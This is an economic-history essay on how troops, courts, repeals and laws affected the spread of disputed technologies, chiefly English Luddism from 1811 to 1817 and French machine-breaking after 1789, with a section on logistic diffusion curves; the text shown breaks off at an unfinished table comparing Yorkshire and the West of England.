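# How state force and law have sped up or slowed disputed technologies, from machine-breaking to AI

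## How law and force can change the speed at which a technology spreads

The rollout of a technology is its spread from first commercial use to general use. Most rollouts cause little public argument. In a contested rollout, people who expect to lose from the technology try to stop it, slow it or change its terms by means other than declining to buy it, such as petitions, lawsuits, strikes or riots. English textile workers did this in the 1810s, farm labourers in 1830, dockworkers in the 1960s and opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s. In 2025 and 2026, similar disputes arose over AI data centres and driverless vehicles.

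Disputes over new technologies tend to end up with the government. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1992) argued that resistance almost always works outside the market, which makes the attitude of the authorities crucial. Part of the reason, as Mokyr (1997) pointed out in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, is that buyers can support a new technique by paying for it, but someone who dislikes it can only decline to buy it and has no control over what other people buy.

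### Who objects

Workers object when a machine threatens their wages or makes a skill worthless. They seldom object to a machine just because it is new. A skill takes years to learn, and older people find it harder to learn another, so a weaver of fifty takes little comfort in knowing that the weaver's children will do well in the factory. Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, finds that the English machine-breakers of 1811 to 1830 mostly challenged machinery's effects on labour and society. This leaves room for a bargain, because an employer or a government can compensate workers for lost income.

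Neighbours bear a nuisance or a risk from a technology they may neither own nor use, such as smoke, noise, a frightened horse or a possible accident. According to Mokyr's *Innovation and Its Enemies* (1996), uncertainty about public health and safety almost always moves a decision from the market into politics. Neighbours are probably harder to pay off than workers, because there are many of them and the harm they fear may never happen.

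Businesses with money in an older technology have tried to use the law against newer competitors. In 1855 the cabinetmakers' guild of Vienna sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a process for making furniture from bent wood, arguing that he was not a registered cabinetmaker. The suit failed. Later in the century, German shopkeepers persuaded the larger German states to put a special tax on department stores. In China, owners of cargo-carrying sailing boats called junks joined officials who profited from the river trade in lobbying against railways. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) reports that, as a result, railway builders could not get permits, or could get them only for bad terrain, and had to use domestic materials and parts.

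Businesses sometimes conceal their opposition to a competitor's technology. They may support a law that appears to be about safety, or encourage workers to protest. Around 1890, American meatpackers pushed for federal meat inspection in the hope of holding off competition from refrigerated railway cars, but to the public they seemed to be concerned about safety. In *The machine breakers*, the historian Eric Hobsbawm (1952) quotes an observer of 1834 who accused many cotton masters of stirring up strikes against the first manufacturers to install larger spinning machines.

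### What a government can do

A government can help a technology spread by using police, troops and courts to stop and punish people who obstruct it. Britain deployed 12,000 troops against the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in organised groups between 1811 and 1817. A government can also remove old protections, as Parliament did in 1809 when it repealed a 1551 law against the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth.

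Other responses, known as accommodation, give something to the opponents. A government may let a machine operate but restrict its use, as the British red flag acts did by requiring someone to walk ahead of each steam vehicle on the road. It may pay opponents for their consent, or encourage employers to do so, as when shipping companies on the American Pacific coast paid into a fund for dockworkers in return for freedom to introduce new cargo methods. Or it may guarantee jobs, as British statute did for registered dockworkers.

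Mokyr gives three reasons why people who lose from a new technology are rarely compensated directly. Somebody has to identify the losers and measure what each has lost. People who expect compensation have less reason to look for other work. The winners are numerous and scattered, and each would prefer that the others paid.

Finally, a government can require permission to build or operate a technology, and then grant, delay or withdraw that permission. Each permit, lawsuit or local vote that can stop a project is a veto point. Opponents who want a restriction must get a law passed, but under a permit system they need to win at only one veto point, while the promoter must get past all of them.

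Governments combine these methods freely. After weavers rioted in the West of England in 1726 and 1727, ministers urged both sides to settle. Parliament then approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted, and in return they offered what Hobsbawm calls a perfunctory apology.

### The diffusion curve

To say that a law "slowed" a technology is vague until one says what slowed. The usual tool is the diffusion curve, which plots the share of possible users who have adopted a technology against time. It is usually S-shaped. Few people adopt at first, because the thing is unproven; then adoption accelerates as users see it work; then it levels off as the supply of people still to convert runs out. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic:

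share = c / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

Here t is the number of years since the rollout began, and exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The ceiling c is the share the technology finally reaches. The speed k sets how steeply the curve climbs. The midpoint m is the year when the share passes half the ceiling.

Take a technology that everyone will eventually use, so c = 1, with k = 0.4 a year and m = 10 years. In year 5 the power is −0.4 × (5 − 10) = 2, exp(2) is about 7.4, and the share is 1/8.4, or 12%. In year 10 the power is zero and the share is exactly half. In year 15 it is 88%. (In year 0 the formula gives about 2%, which stands for the first commercial users.)

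Opponents or lawmakers could interfere in three ways. A five-year ban delays the start and moves the midpoint from year 10 to year 15. A burden on every user slows the spread. If it halves k to 0.2 and the rollout still begins from the same 2%, the midpoint moves from year 10 to year 20. A prohibition covering half of all uses lowers the ceiling to c = 0.5.

| Rollout | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
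|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |
| Later start (m = 15) | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | over 99% |
| Slower spread (k = 0.2, m = 20) | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 88% |
| Lower ceiling (c = 0.5) | 6% | 25% | 44% | 49% | 50% |

The later start delays every level of adoption by five years. The slower spread delays 12% adoption by five years, 50% by ten and 88% by fifteen. With the lower ceiling, half of the possible users never get the technology. In year 10, the later start and the slower spread both give 12% adoption, so an observer with only that figure could not tell which had happened. This is a problem for studying any dispute still in its first decade.

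The three numbers come from a study of seed. Hybrid corn, a cross between inbred strains that yielded 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn, reached American farms in the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to its spread, region by region, and so reduced the differences between places to differences in origin, slope and ceiling. The differences were large. By the account in Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, parts of Iowa had 10% of their corn acreage in hybrids by 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia not until after 1948. Most of the Corn Belt ended near 100%, while the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota levelled off at 30 to 60%. (With Griliches's slope of 1.00, the climb from 12% to 88% takes four years, and with 0.5 it takes eight; at the 0.4 of the example it takes ten.)

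The differences were mostly due to profit. Seed companies went first to the areas with the biggest markets, and farmers switched fastest where the extra yield was worth most. This suggests that a ban on sale delays the start, while a tax, a speed limit or a duty to keep redundant workers on the payroll reduces the gain from switching and so should slow the spread or lower the ceiling on adoption. Legal or institutional factors also played a small part in the case of corn, as Griliches mentions obstacles to private seed companies as one reason the Southeast started late.

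Resistance can also move a technology elsewhere without reducing its overall use, so a national adoption curve may not show the effect. James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once. According to Spartacus Educational's *James Hargreaves*, spinners in Lancashire marched on his house and destroyed the equipment, and he moved to Nottingham, which gained some jennies as Lancashire lost some. The motives for such moves are hard to establish. Richard Arkwright, who developed a rival spinning machine, also left Lancashire for Nottingham in 1768. Belper Research's *People* says he was escaping machine-breakers, while Derwent Valley Mills' *Key Figures* says he was looking for investors, and both may be true.

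### Why delay is hard to measure

The delay due to a riot or a law is the gap between the technology's actual adoption curve and an unobservable counterfactual, the curve it would have followed without that riot or law.

Technologies do not normally spread at a predictable pace. *Technology Diffusion Study by Diego A. Comin and Bart Hobijn* (2008) estimates that the average country took 47 years to adopt a typical technology, with wide variation. The pace also varies widely among large firms in a single country. Stokey's *Technology Diffusion* (2020) reviews Edwin Mansfield's work on twelve innovations in American coal, steel, brewing and railways, where the time until half of the firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years. Profitability and the cost of the equipment accounted for nearly all of the variation in speed.

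The farm tractor shows how easily one could misjudge the effect of force on a technology's spread. Tractors came on the American market in 1910, but hardly anyone bought one before 1920, and they then took some forty years to spread. Economists long found this puzzling. Stokey reports Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri's explanation that farm wages stayed flat until the mid-1930s, so a labour-saving machine saved little money, and that tractors improved over time. If farmhands had burned a few hundred tractors in 1912, historians might well have credited them with a decade of delay that would have happened anyway.

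Early machines are often poor, expensive or both. Hobsbawm writes that a new device crosses the "threshold of profit" rather late, and later still when it needs a lot of capital. Before then, many employers do not want to buy it, and a threat from their workers gives them a respectable excuse not to. Hobsbawm thought that machine-breaking sometimes held up mechanisation, but could not determine how much of this success was due to the workers and how much to the "passive Luddism" of employers. Griliches similarly cautions against blaming southern farmers for adopting hybrid corn slowly, because good hybrids for the South hardly existed until the mid-1940s.

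The choice of cases also skews the evidence, because people remember spectacular disputes, which are not a fair sample. Hobsbawm blames the rapid defeat of the Luddites for a widespread belief that machine-breaking never succeeded. A threat that works may leave little to remember. Fear of the weavers of Norwich is supposed to have kept machines out of the city, and if it did, there were no broken machines, trials or troops to write about. History books also mostly cover the technologies that succeeded. Mokyr asks whether airships would have become safe and fast if aviation had not switched to aeroplanes, and calls the answer the outcome of "an experiment never performed". A list of famous inventions that spread despite resistance cannot show that resistance always fails, because it leaves out the inventions that resistance stopped.

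### What would count as good evidence

The most natural way to test the effect of riots or a restrictive law is to compare regions. If two districts were offered the same machine at the same price and had similar wages, but only one had riots or such a law, the difference in adoption is evidence of their effect. The comparison can mislead if machines move between regions. Suppose two counties would each have had 100 machines, but a riot drives 20 of them from one to the other. The counties then have 80 and 120, and the gap of 40 looks like a heavy loss even though the national total is unchanged.

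Comparing the periods before and after a change of law avoids some of that, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Japan had caught up with France in telephones per head by the early 1930s. Its military government of 1932 to 1945 then restricted foreign investment, partly at the urging of domestic producers, and Japan fell behind again until about 1960. Comin and Hobijn attribute the gap to the restrictions, but war and reconstruction in those years would have held back telephones under any investment law. Japanese use of the telegram, the older rival, is more telling. It did not decline at all during the 1930s, although the French had been giving up the telegram since 1920.

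The remaining approach is to compare many technologies at once. Comin and Hobijn studied 20 technologies in 23 countries to see whether institutions open to lobbying slowed mainly those inventions that had a close older competitor. A country's poverty or bad schools should slow inventions with and without such a competitor, so a difference between the two groups suggests that lobbying was the cause. This method deals well with the problem that no one can observe how fast a technology would have spread without lobbying. It is weaker on the choice of cases, since all 20 are major technologies that spread widely somewhere. Their model also assumes that political barriers never stop a technology permanently.

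For a single dispute, the most persuasive evidence usually combines adoption figures by district and year, prices that show whether the machine was worth buying, and letters or accounts in which owners explain why they waited.

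## Repealing protective laws and punishing machine-breakers: English textiles, 1802 to 1817

In the early nineteenth century the British government helped the owners of new textile machines in two ways. Parliament repealed old laws that workers had used to keep machines and untrained labour out of their trades. When workers then broke the machines, ministers sent troops, paid spies and asked Parliament for the death penalty. Machines took over cloth-making in the following decades, but it is much less clear that the troops and hangings sped this up.

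### The laws that Parliament removed

Tudor parliaments had regulated the cloth trade closely. Besides the 1551 law against gig mills, a statute of 1555 stopped woollen manufacturers from hiring weavers who had not served an apprenticeship. The Statute of Artificers of 1563 required seven years' apprenticeship in many trades and empowered magistrates to fix wages. The framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-worked frames, had a royal charter from Charles II. According to *Engines of Mischief* (Randall, 2006), the charter provided for the destruction of frames that made "spurious articles".

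By 1800 many employers ignored these rules, but workers could still go to court over them. Anyone thinking of buying a gig mill therefore had to consider the risk of a lawsuit. Griffin mentions an unsuccessful prosecution in 1795 over an experimental gig mill near Marlborough.

Parliament acted first against strikes, through the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800. These made it a crime for workers to band together for higher wages or shorter hours, and let magistrates jail offenders for up to three months without a jury trial. Unions survived the ban. Randall ranks the union of the croppers, who finished woollen cloth in Yorkshire, among the most powerful provincial craft unions of the period.

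After cloth workers in Wiltshire attacked mills in 1802, workers asked Parliament to enforce the woollen statutes and manufacturers asked it to repeal them. Parliament suspended the statutes for a year in 1803, renewed the suspension annually, and repealed them in 1809. The owners of the large new Yorkshire mills led the campaign for repeal.

Parliament also refused cotton weavers' requests for a new law setting a minimum wage. In 1808 the weavers held mass meetings in Manchester, where soldiers shot two of them dead. They then went on strike. By Griffin's account they won a 20% pay rise, but employers cut wages again when trade stagnated late in 1810.

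Parliament repealed the wage-setting clauses of the 1563 statute in 1813 and its apprenticeship clauses in 1814. The worst of the machine-breaking was over by then, so these repeals cannot have provoked it, though the repeal of 1809 could have. The historian E. P. Thompson, whom Randall quotes with approval, placed Luddism "at the crisis-point in the abrogation of paternalist legislation".

The 1809 repeal may also have directly sped up the adoption of shearing frames, which cropped cloth by machine. William Horsfall installed them at his mill near Huddersfield in 1807, but Randall finds that other large manufacturers followed only from 1809, and attributes the delay at least partly to fear of retaliation. The 1551 law had never covered shearing frames, so if the repeal encouraged manufacturers to buy them, it probably did so by showing which side Parliament would take.

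### What the machines did

Woollen cloth came off the loom with a rough surface. Croppers (called shearmen in the West of England) raised the loose fibres, or nap, and then cut them level with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the nap by drawing the cloth over turning rollers set with teasels, the prickly heads of a plant. The shearing frame cut the nap with shears that it mechanically worked and moved across the cloth. Together, the machines left croppers with very little to do. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, notes that shearing frames could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth but needed less skill and experience.

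East Midlands knitters worked on frames, which had been in use for some two hundred years. Most rented their frames and paid the weekly rent whether or not they had work. The quarrel was over a new use of the wide frame, which produced a flat sheet of knitted material. Hosiers, the merchants who supplied the yarn and sold the stockings, had long used wide frames for pantaloons without dispute, but in the 1800s some began to cut stocking shapes out of the sheet and sew them up. These "cut-ups" were cheaper and worse than stockings knitted to shape, and women and apprentices could make them after little training. They threatened skilled knitters' wages and the reputation of the trade.

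The power loom wove cloth by water or steam power and threatened the weavers who worked hand looms at home. Edmund Cartwright invented one in the 1780s, but it did not work well. A Manchester factory that tried an improved version burned down in 1791 or 1792, and weavers probably set the fire. Randall dates the first economically viable power loom to about 1811, and even then it was suitable only for coarse calico, a plain cotton cloth.

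### The risings of 1811 and 1812

The machines spread at a bad time for workers. Britain's economic war against Napoleon had closed foreign markets, and the United States had shut its ports to British ships in 1809. The harvests of 1810 and 1811 were poor, so food prices rose as wages and employment fell.

In February 1811 framework knitters at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, broke into workshops and removed the jack-wires from frames that were making cut-ups. This disabled the frames without lasting damage. Griffin says the knitters left the wires in local churches as "hostages" for the hosiers' good behaviour. The hosiers did not give way, and on 11 March a crowd at Arnold smashed 50 or 60 frames. After a quiet summer the attacks resumed in November. At Bulwell a Luddite was shot dead as the group stormed a hosier's house. The others broke all the wide frames inside but left the ordinary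 ones alone. Later the Luddites also broke ordinary frames whose owners paid below the customary rate.

By February 1812 the Midland Luddites had made at least 100 attacks and broken about 1,000 of the region's roughly 25,000 frames, or about 4%. The broken frames were worth between £6,000 and £10,000.

In Yorkshire, the croppers attacked shearing frames, beginning with small workshops around Huddersfield in February 1812. Many of the small masters who owned these workshops had bought machines reluctantly, because they could not otherwise compete with the big mills. James Brook of Honley had taken his new frame apart before the Luddites arrived, but they smashed the pieces and left all his hand shears undamaged. By early April, most of the small masters had dismantled their frames or lost them.

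The large mills were harder to attack. On 9 April about 300 people broke into Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury and did £700 of damage. Three days later another large party attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, but Cartwright had fortified the windows with flagstones and had soldiers sleeping inside. The attackers failed to break down the doors and left two dying men behind. Some croppers then turned to murder. They shot at Cartwright and missed, and at the end of April they killed Horsfall as he rode home from market.

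The rising in Lancashire and Cheshire was more confused, mixing attacks on power looms with food riots and radical politics. Crowds of thousands attacked factories at Stockport and Middleton in daylight. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 power looms, causing a loss of more than £6,000.

### Troops, spies and rewards

Randall puts about 7,000 regular troops around Manchester, 4,000 in the Midlands and nearly 2,000 in Yorkshire, which is close to Hobsbawm's figure of 12,000. Local militia regiments, made up of part-time soldiers called up for the emergency, brought the total to perhaps 35,000. The government could also use these troops more easily than it could have a generation earlier, because it had built 155 barracks in industrial districts since 1792.

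General Thomas Maitland, who commanded in the north, marched his whole force through Manchester in a three-day parade. One of his officers, Captain Raynes, led a detachment that hid in the hills by day and hunted for gangs by night. Magistrates arrested many suspects and interrogated them harshly, probably with torture in some cases.

Rewards did little at first. Nottingham's civic leaders and hosiers raised £2,000 for informers, and Huddersfield's manufacturers offered 500 guineas, but the Luddites' neighbours kept quiet. Hobsbawm writes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although many small masters must have known who had broken their frames. Maitland also failed to find a suitable spy, because anyone who wanted to join the croppers had to show that he could finish cloth. The authorities eventually solved the Horsfall case by persuading a conspirator, Benjamin Walker,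 to testify against the others. Executed Today's *14 Luddites at York* reports that Walker never received the £2,000 reward and ended up a beggar in London.

The timing makes it hard to credit the army with stopping the machine-breaking. Troops were in Nottingham by November 1811 and soldiers helped defend Rawfolds, but the main build-up began in April 1812, and by the end of that month attacks on machines had largely ceased in all three regions. By then the large mills were too well defended to attack, partly because of their owners' efforts. Binfield attributes the end of Luddism to suppression by soldiers and spies, some concessions on wages and machines, cheaper food, and the lifting of trade restrictions that had closed foreign markets.

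### The Frame-Breaking Act and the hangings

Under an Act of 1788, frame-breakers already faced up to fourteen years' transportation (exile to a penal colony). Even earlier, by the 1760s, destroying silk-making equipment was a capital offence, according to Bodleian Libraries' *Leopard-Spotted Satin, or Crime as Protest* (2025).

The Home Secretary, Richard Ryder, introduced a bill on 14 February 1812 to make frame-breaking punishable by death. Bathurst, who supported it, argued that peace would be well worth the loss of "a few lives". The poet Lord Byron opposed the bill in the House of Lords. George Coldham, the town clerk of Nottingham, wanted the Luddites crushed but in effect opposed the bill too, warning ministers that informers would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man.

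*The Frame Breaking Act* became law on 20 March 1812 and was due to expire on 1 March 1814. It covered stocking and lace frames and mills that prepared yarn for them, but did not mention shearing frames or power looms. Anyone with a rented frame at home had to report its destruction to the owner within 24 hours and to a magistrate within 48, or face a fine and prison. This clause targeted knitters who let the Luddites in and then claimed to have seen nothing.

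Frame-breaking in the Midlands died down around the time the Act passed. Randall thinks that the threat of hanging and the extra troops changed the mood there, although the Act was useless for securing convictions. The first men tried after it passed had committed their offences earlier, so the judges applied the 1788 Act and transported two of them for fourteen years and three for seven.

In December 1813 a second *Frame Breaking Act* replaced the death penalty with transportation for between seven years and life. In the debate, recorded in Hansard's *Frame Breakers' Bill*, one member was convinced that the death penalty had deterred many victims from prosecuting, since many of the offenders were boys and girls of 16 or 17. Another thought keeping the death penalty would have been more merciful, because it would have frightened people out of committing the crime. After further outbreaks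 in 1814 and 1816, Parliament passed *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames* in July 1817, which restored the death penalty until August 1820.

Nobody seems to have been hanged under the 1812 Act. Judges instead used older laws against murder, burglary, robbery and the demolition of mills. Wikipedia's *Destruction of Stocking Frames, etc. Act 1812* puts the number of Luddites hanged while the Act was in force at 60 to 70, but finds no death sentence based on it. Other counts give a little over thirty hangings in 1812 and 1813. The totals depend partly on who counts as a Luddite, since some of those executed in these years were food rioters.

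The trials at York in January 1813 are the clearest example. On 8 January the authorities hanged three men, George Mellor, William Thorpe and Thomas Smith, for the murder of Horsfall. Four days later the judge condemned fifteen more. According to the sentencing speech, reprinted in Luddite Bicentenary's *Baron Thomson passes sentence on the convicted Luddites* (2013), ten had robbed houses of arms, money or other goods, and five had taken part in the attack on Rawfolds. One of the robbers, John Lumb, had his sentence reduced to transportation for life. The other fourteen were hanged on 16 January, in two groups of seven, leaving 56 or 57 children without a father.

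Of the seventeen men hanged at York, three were convicted of murder, nine of burglary or robbery, and five of attacking a mill. None could have been hanged under the Frame-Breaking Act, because it did not cover the shearing frames that Yorkshire Luddites broke. The judge also sentenced six men to seven years' transportation for administering a secret oath or helping to do so. One of them, John Baines, had sworn in a new member just before a law making this punishable by death came into force.

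The judge hoped the executions would deter others, and they probably did. Yorkshire Luddism ended that winter, apart from a few threatening letters. In the Midlands, where frame-breaking was easier and had a longer history, it kept recurring until 1817 whatever the penalty.

### Bargaining by riot

Hobsbawm calls much of this violence "collective bargaining by riot". He distinguishes attacks meant to pressure an employer from attacks meant to get rid of a machine. Coal miners who burned the winding gear at a pit wanted higher pay and had no objection to the gear itself. The damage hurt the owner and kept strike-breakers from working the pit.

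Machine-breaking suited knitters particularly well because they worked in scattered villages, had no strike fund, and could not easily stop a neighbour from taking in work. In 1814 the town clerk of Nottingham explained why some knitters could nevertheless strike against the firm of J. and George Ray. Most of the firm's knitters owned their machines, so they could withdraw both their labour and their equipment. Firms that rented out machines had far more control over their workers, and the clerk thought that breaking the frames was perhaps the most effective way to coerce those firms.

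Griffin disputes one part of Hobsbawm's argument, that riot served as a substitute where organised unions hardly existed. The Wiltshire shearmen of 1802 had a union and rioted anyway. Randall shows that the knitters were well organised too. In April 1812 they collected more than 10,000 signatures for a petition within days. They probably broke frames because employers ignored their other forms of pressure, and they kept petitioning and negotiating throughout.

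The frame-breakers won concessions for a while. Two weeks after the first frames were smashed in March 1811, a meeting of Nottingham hosiers recommended a return to the old prices for properly shaped stockings, and a truce held through the summer. In November the hosiers improved their offer, and some silk hosiers added sixpence a pair. The knitters published a notice thanking the firms that had signed and listing their names, and those firms could assume their frames were safe.

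These agreements failed because they were voluntary. A hosier who kept paying low rates could undersell everyone who had signed. Only a law could have bound the whole trade, and the knitters asked Parliament for one in 1812. The Commons weakened their bill, and the Lords rejected it in July. Lord Sidmouth, the new Home Secretary, hoped that nobody would ever propose such a principle in that House again.

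In Yorkshire the croppers forced most small workshops to remove their machines, and the owners did not dare to put them back that year. The large mills kept using theirs and could now undercut the small masters who had obeyed the Luddites. In Lancashire the weavers won no general concession, although one firm gave in. Daniel Burton and Sons of Middleton had beaten off two attacks on their mill, with five rioters fatally wounded in the first, but the crowd burned Burton's house. The firm then announced that it would stop using its power looms. Its insurers were said to have refused to cover the losses.

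### Did repression speed up mechanisation?

We can learn little about this from the Midland risings, because the government was protecting a type of machine that had been in general use for generations, and the dispute was about what employers made on it and how much they paid workers. Power looms and shearing frames are better test cases.

The Leeds journalist Edward Baines published the best-known counts of power looms in 1835. The growth rates are calculated from his figures.

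| Year | Power looms in Britain | Average growth per year since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 2,400 | |
| 1820 | 14,150 | 29% |
| 1829 | 55,500 | 16% |
| 1833 | 100,000 | 16% |

This seems at first to support the view that repression worked. The government crushed the weavers' rising in 1812, and the number of power looms rose almost sixfold by 1820. Investors had faced a real threat. The fire at Westhoughton alone destroyed looms equal to 7% of Britain's 1813 total, and a manufacturer who expected a similar attack could reasonably have decided to wait. Burton went further, even though soldiers had come to his aid.

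Other explanations could account for the same figures. The power loom had only just become worth buying in 1811, and then only for coarse cloth, so one would expect few looms in 1813 and rapid growth afterwards, with or without riots, as engineers kept improving it. The government lifted its restrictions on trade in June 1812 and the war with France ended in 1815, which reopened foreign markets and gave mill owners a reason to expand. All of this happened within three or four years of the hangings.

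Power looms did not spread especially fast, even with the army's support. Roughly 240,000 people still wove cotton by hand in 1820, and more than 200,000 did so in 1833. Troops could make the looms safer to own, but not much cheaper than hand weavers. Hand weavers' wages had fallen so far that a manufacturer could often make more money by hiring them than by buying looms, particularly for finer cloth that power looms wove badly. Hand weavers also cost the manufacturer almost nothing when trade was slack, because they worked at home.

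Two later comparisons suggest that force mattered less than profit. In 1826 Lancashire weavers attacked 21 factories and broke about 1,000 power looms, more than the Luddites had broken. If the number of looms grew steadily between Baines's counts, Britain had about 35,000 that year, so the rioters broke about 3% of them. Growth was no slower after 1829 than before. Scotland had no Luddite rising to suppress, yet the number of power looms there rose from 2,000 in 1820 to 10,000 in 1829, a faster rate than in England. This is weak evidence about the years just after 1812, and Scottish mill owners could also count on the army, but mechanisation does not seem to have depended on a military campaign.

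Economic historians have often treated the resistance as unimportant. Mokyr portrays the English machine-breakers as making a last stand with little chance of success, and David Landes thinks workers' opposition hardly affected the pace of industrialisation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that repression sped up industrialisation, because suppressing resistance that could barely slow the machines would have achieved little. Both views can be right only if the resistance failed because of the repression. That is close to Mokyr's own position, since he considers the authorities' attitude crucial.

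Alessandro Nuvolari responded to this view of the machine-breakers in a 2002 article, *The "Machine Breakers" and the Industrial Revolution*. He argued that they were fighting over which machines employers would use and on what terms, and that such conflict helped shape the path of technical change. The first claim is well supported. The Luddites at Bulwell distinguished wide frames from ordinary ones, and Hobsbawm describes Lancashire rioters of 1778 to 1780 who spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which only factories could use. It is harder to find a case in Lancashire or Yorkshire where the workers' preferred machine prevailed, because large jennies, shearing frames and power looms all spread.

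The shearing frame is the strongest case that repression had an effect. It was ready for use and making money for its owners, and by Randall's account fear had kept buyers away. Removing that fear should have sped up its spread. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) quotes figures in which the number of gig mills in Yorkshire rose from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, and the number of machine-worked shears from 100 to 1,462. By 1817, 1,170 of 3,378 croppers had no work and another 1,445 had only part-time work.

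The repeal of the woollen statutes, the York hangings and the end of the war all fall between those two dates, and nobody seems to have counted the machines in between, so the figures can't separate the effects of these events. The Luddites slowed the spread of shearing frames in small workshops in 1812, but the figures show that any halt in Yorkshire as a whole had ended within five years, and there is no sign that the Luddites reduced the number of frames eventually adopted.

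## When employers cannot count on protection: France after 1789 and the West of England

France after 1789 comes closer than England in 1812 to showing how employers behave without state protection, because English mill owners could mostly count on the army. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) argues that French employers put off buying machines because the authorities could not, or dared not, protect them from revolutionary crowds. English employers faced no revolution and had the support of troops and courts. Horn thinks this difference helps explain why England was about a generation ahead of France in technology by 1815.

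### Normandy, Troyes and Saint-Étienne

In the late 1780s the French state helped manufacturers copy English textile machines, especially in Normandy. On 14 July 1789, the day Parisians stormed the Bastille, two or three hundred woollen workers from Darnétal broke past the royal troops guarding the bridges at Rouen and attacked workshops in the suburb of Saint-Sever. At one cotton firm the crowd smashed the door with paving stones and destroyed thirty machines before the firm's workers, armed by the owners, drove it off. Attacks continued until October. An account catalogued by Maneuvrier-Hervieu describes one crowd at Rouen breaking spinning machines that a parish priest had set up in a cemetery enclosure. In all, rioters destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, including nearly all those that manufacturers had recently bought from Britain or built to English designs.

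The authorities in Rouen did use force. The city militia killed five rioters, the courts had six people hanged for a riot in early August, and officials placed cannon on the roads from the industrial suburbs. Employers still lost confidence, and early in 1790 a provincial commission reported that it could hardly get anyone to use the new machines, even with a bonus for skilled workers. In the textile town of Yvetot, a committee looking for ways to employ the poor recommended switching from cotton to linen, because linen needed no new machinery and would give the unemployed nothing to attack.

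At Troyes, in Champagne, a crowd murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, on 9 September 1789. The killing may have had little to do with machines. Horn reports that placards had accused Huez of favouring them, but Chambru and Maneuvrier-Hervieu (2021), in a database of historical riots, describe a crowd enraged by a grocer who was selling spoiled rice flour during a grain shortage, and do not mention machines. The rioters did also wreck a few new spinning machines in the basements of wealthy citizens, and the city's rulers responded the next day by banning mechanised spinning, although this put at least 800 people out of work.

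Several large firms in Troyes then quietly dropped plans to buy Arkwright's spinning machines. In 1791 a group of manufacturers told the National Assembly that they had stopped investing because rioters often attacked machines. They were asking for public money, which gave them a motive to blame the rioters, but they had also switched to making linen and fine cottons woven by hand from thread spun elsewhere. That same year, hundreds of women who spun by hand gathered and stopped the introduction of jennies. Large investment in machinery resumed only under the Consulate, the government that Napoleon headed from 1799. The crowd had delayed mechanization in Troyes by about ten years while breaking very few machines.

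Saint-Étienne, a metalworking city near Lyon, had a longer record of resistance. Between 1785 and the spring of 1789 its workers acted at least seven times to keep out new machinery or drive away foreign craftsmen, and the city government openly took their side. Jacques Sauvade nevertheless spent six years and 5,000 livres on a workshop where dies stamped forks, buckles and locks out of sheet metal from a water-powered rolling mill. On 1 September 1789 a crowd of fork-makers gathered outside. Sauvade promised to hold off until people believed the workshop would provide jobs, then removed two cylinders essential to the rolling mill and gave them to the mayor for safekeeping.

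By morning the cylinders had disappeared. A crowd took the machines apart and burned the workshop. The troops arrived too late, possibly on purpose. After two years of demands, Sauvade received 1,500 livres, less than a third of the original investment. Sauvade also invented a ribbon-making machine, patented in 1791, but concluded that the workers of Saint-Étienne would never let anyone use it.

Sauvade moved the fork business to Mirecourt in the Vosges, in eastern France, where the metalworkers accepted the machines. Fork-making flourished there well into the nineteenth century but died out around Saint-Étienne. The industry had relocated within France, but Horn argues that the country still lost something, because Saint-Étienne was the better site and scattering inventors among small towns made it harder for France to develop a manufacturing center like Birmingham.

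### English employers under threat

Horn contrasts Sauvade with James Hargreaves, who moved to Nottinghamshire after crowds in Lancashire destroyed his spinning jennies. Nottinghamshire was notorious for machine-breaking, and Horn finds the choice incomprehensible by continental standards. An inventor who trusted the authorities could take that risk. But the contrast is weaker than it looks, because Nottinghamshire's machine-breakers were knitters, who used yarn and did not compete with a machine that made it. Like Sauvade, Hargreaves left the people whose work his invention threatened and set up among people who could tolerate it.

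A better example for Horn's argument is Samuel Bamford, who ran a mill at Twerton, near Bath. In April 1793 woolcombers were threatening to attack a new combing machine, so Bamford wrote to the War Secretary, who sent a troop of dragoons to Bath (von Behr 2023, *The Cloth Industry of Twerton from the 1780s to the 1820s*). The machine stayed, and ran day and night. One comber told a parliamentary committee that it cleared 18 pounds of wool an hour, as much as the best workers could do in thirty hours.

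In December 1797 a crowd of 800 or 900 armed shearmen and their supporters decided to hang Bamford and burn the mill. A magistrate learned of the plan and brought in soldiers, and cavalry scattered the 150 or so men who came. Bamford's firm survived but went bankrupt in the trade depression of 1801–2.

Machines were less safe in some English towns. Horn notes that an attack at Leicester in 1787 seems to have discouraged mechanised spinning there for a generation.

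### The West of England and Yorkshire

The West of England (the cloth districts of Gloucestershire, Wiltshire and Somerset) led the English woollen trade in 1700. By 1850 it was a backwater and the West Riding of Yorkshire dominated. Randall (1989), in *Work, culture and resistance to machinery in the West of England*, attributes part of this reversal to workers' resistance. Workers in the West mounted major opposition to every innovation, while in the West Riding resistance was an obstacle in only one major case. Both regions had the same Parliament and army, so national policy cannot explain the difference.

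The dates below come mainly from von Behr and from British History Online's *Textile industries since 1550*, a history of the Wiltshire trade. The scribbling machine opened and mixed raw wool before spinning. The fly-shuttle let one weaver do the work of two on a broad loom.

| Machine | Yorkshire | West of England |
|---|---|---|
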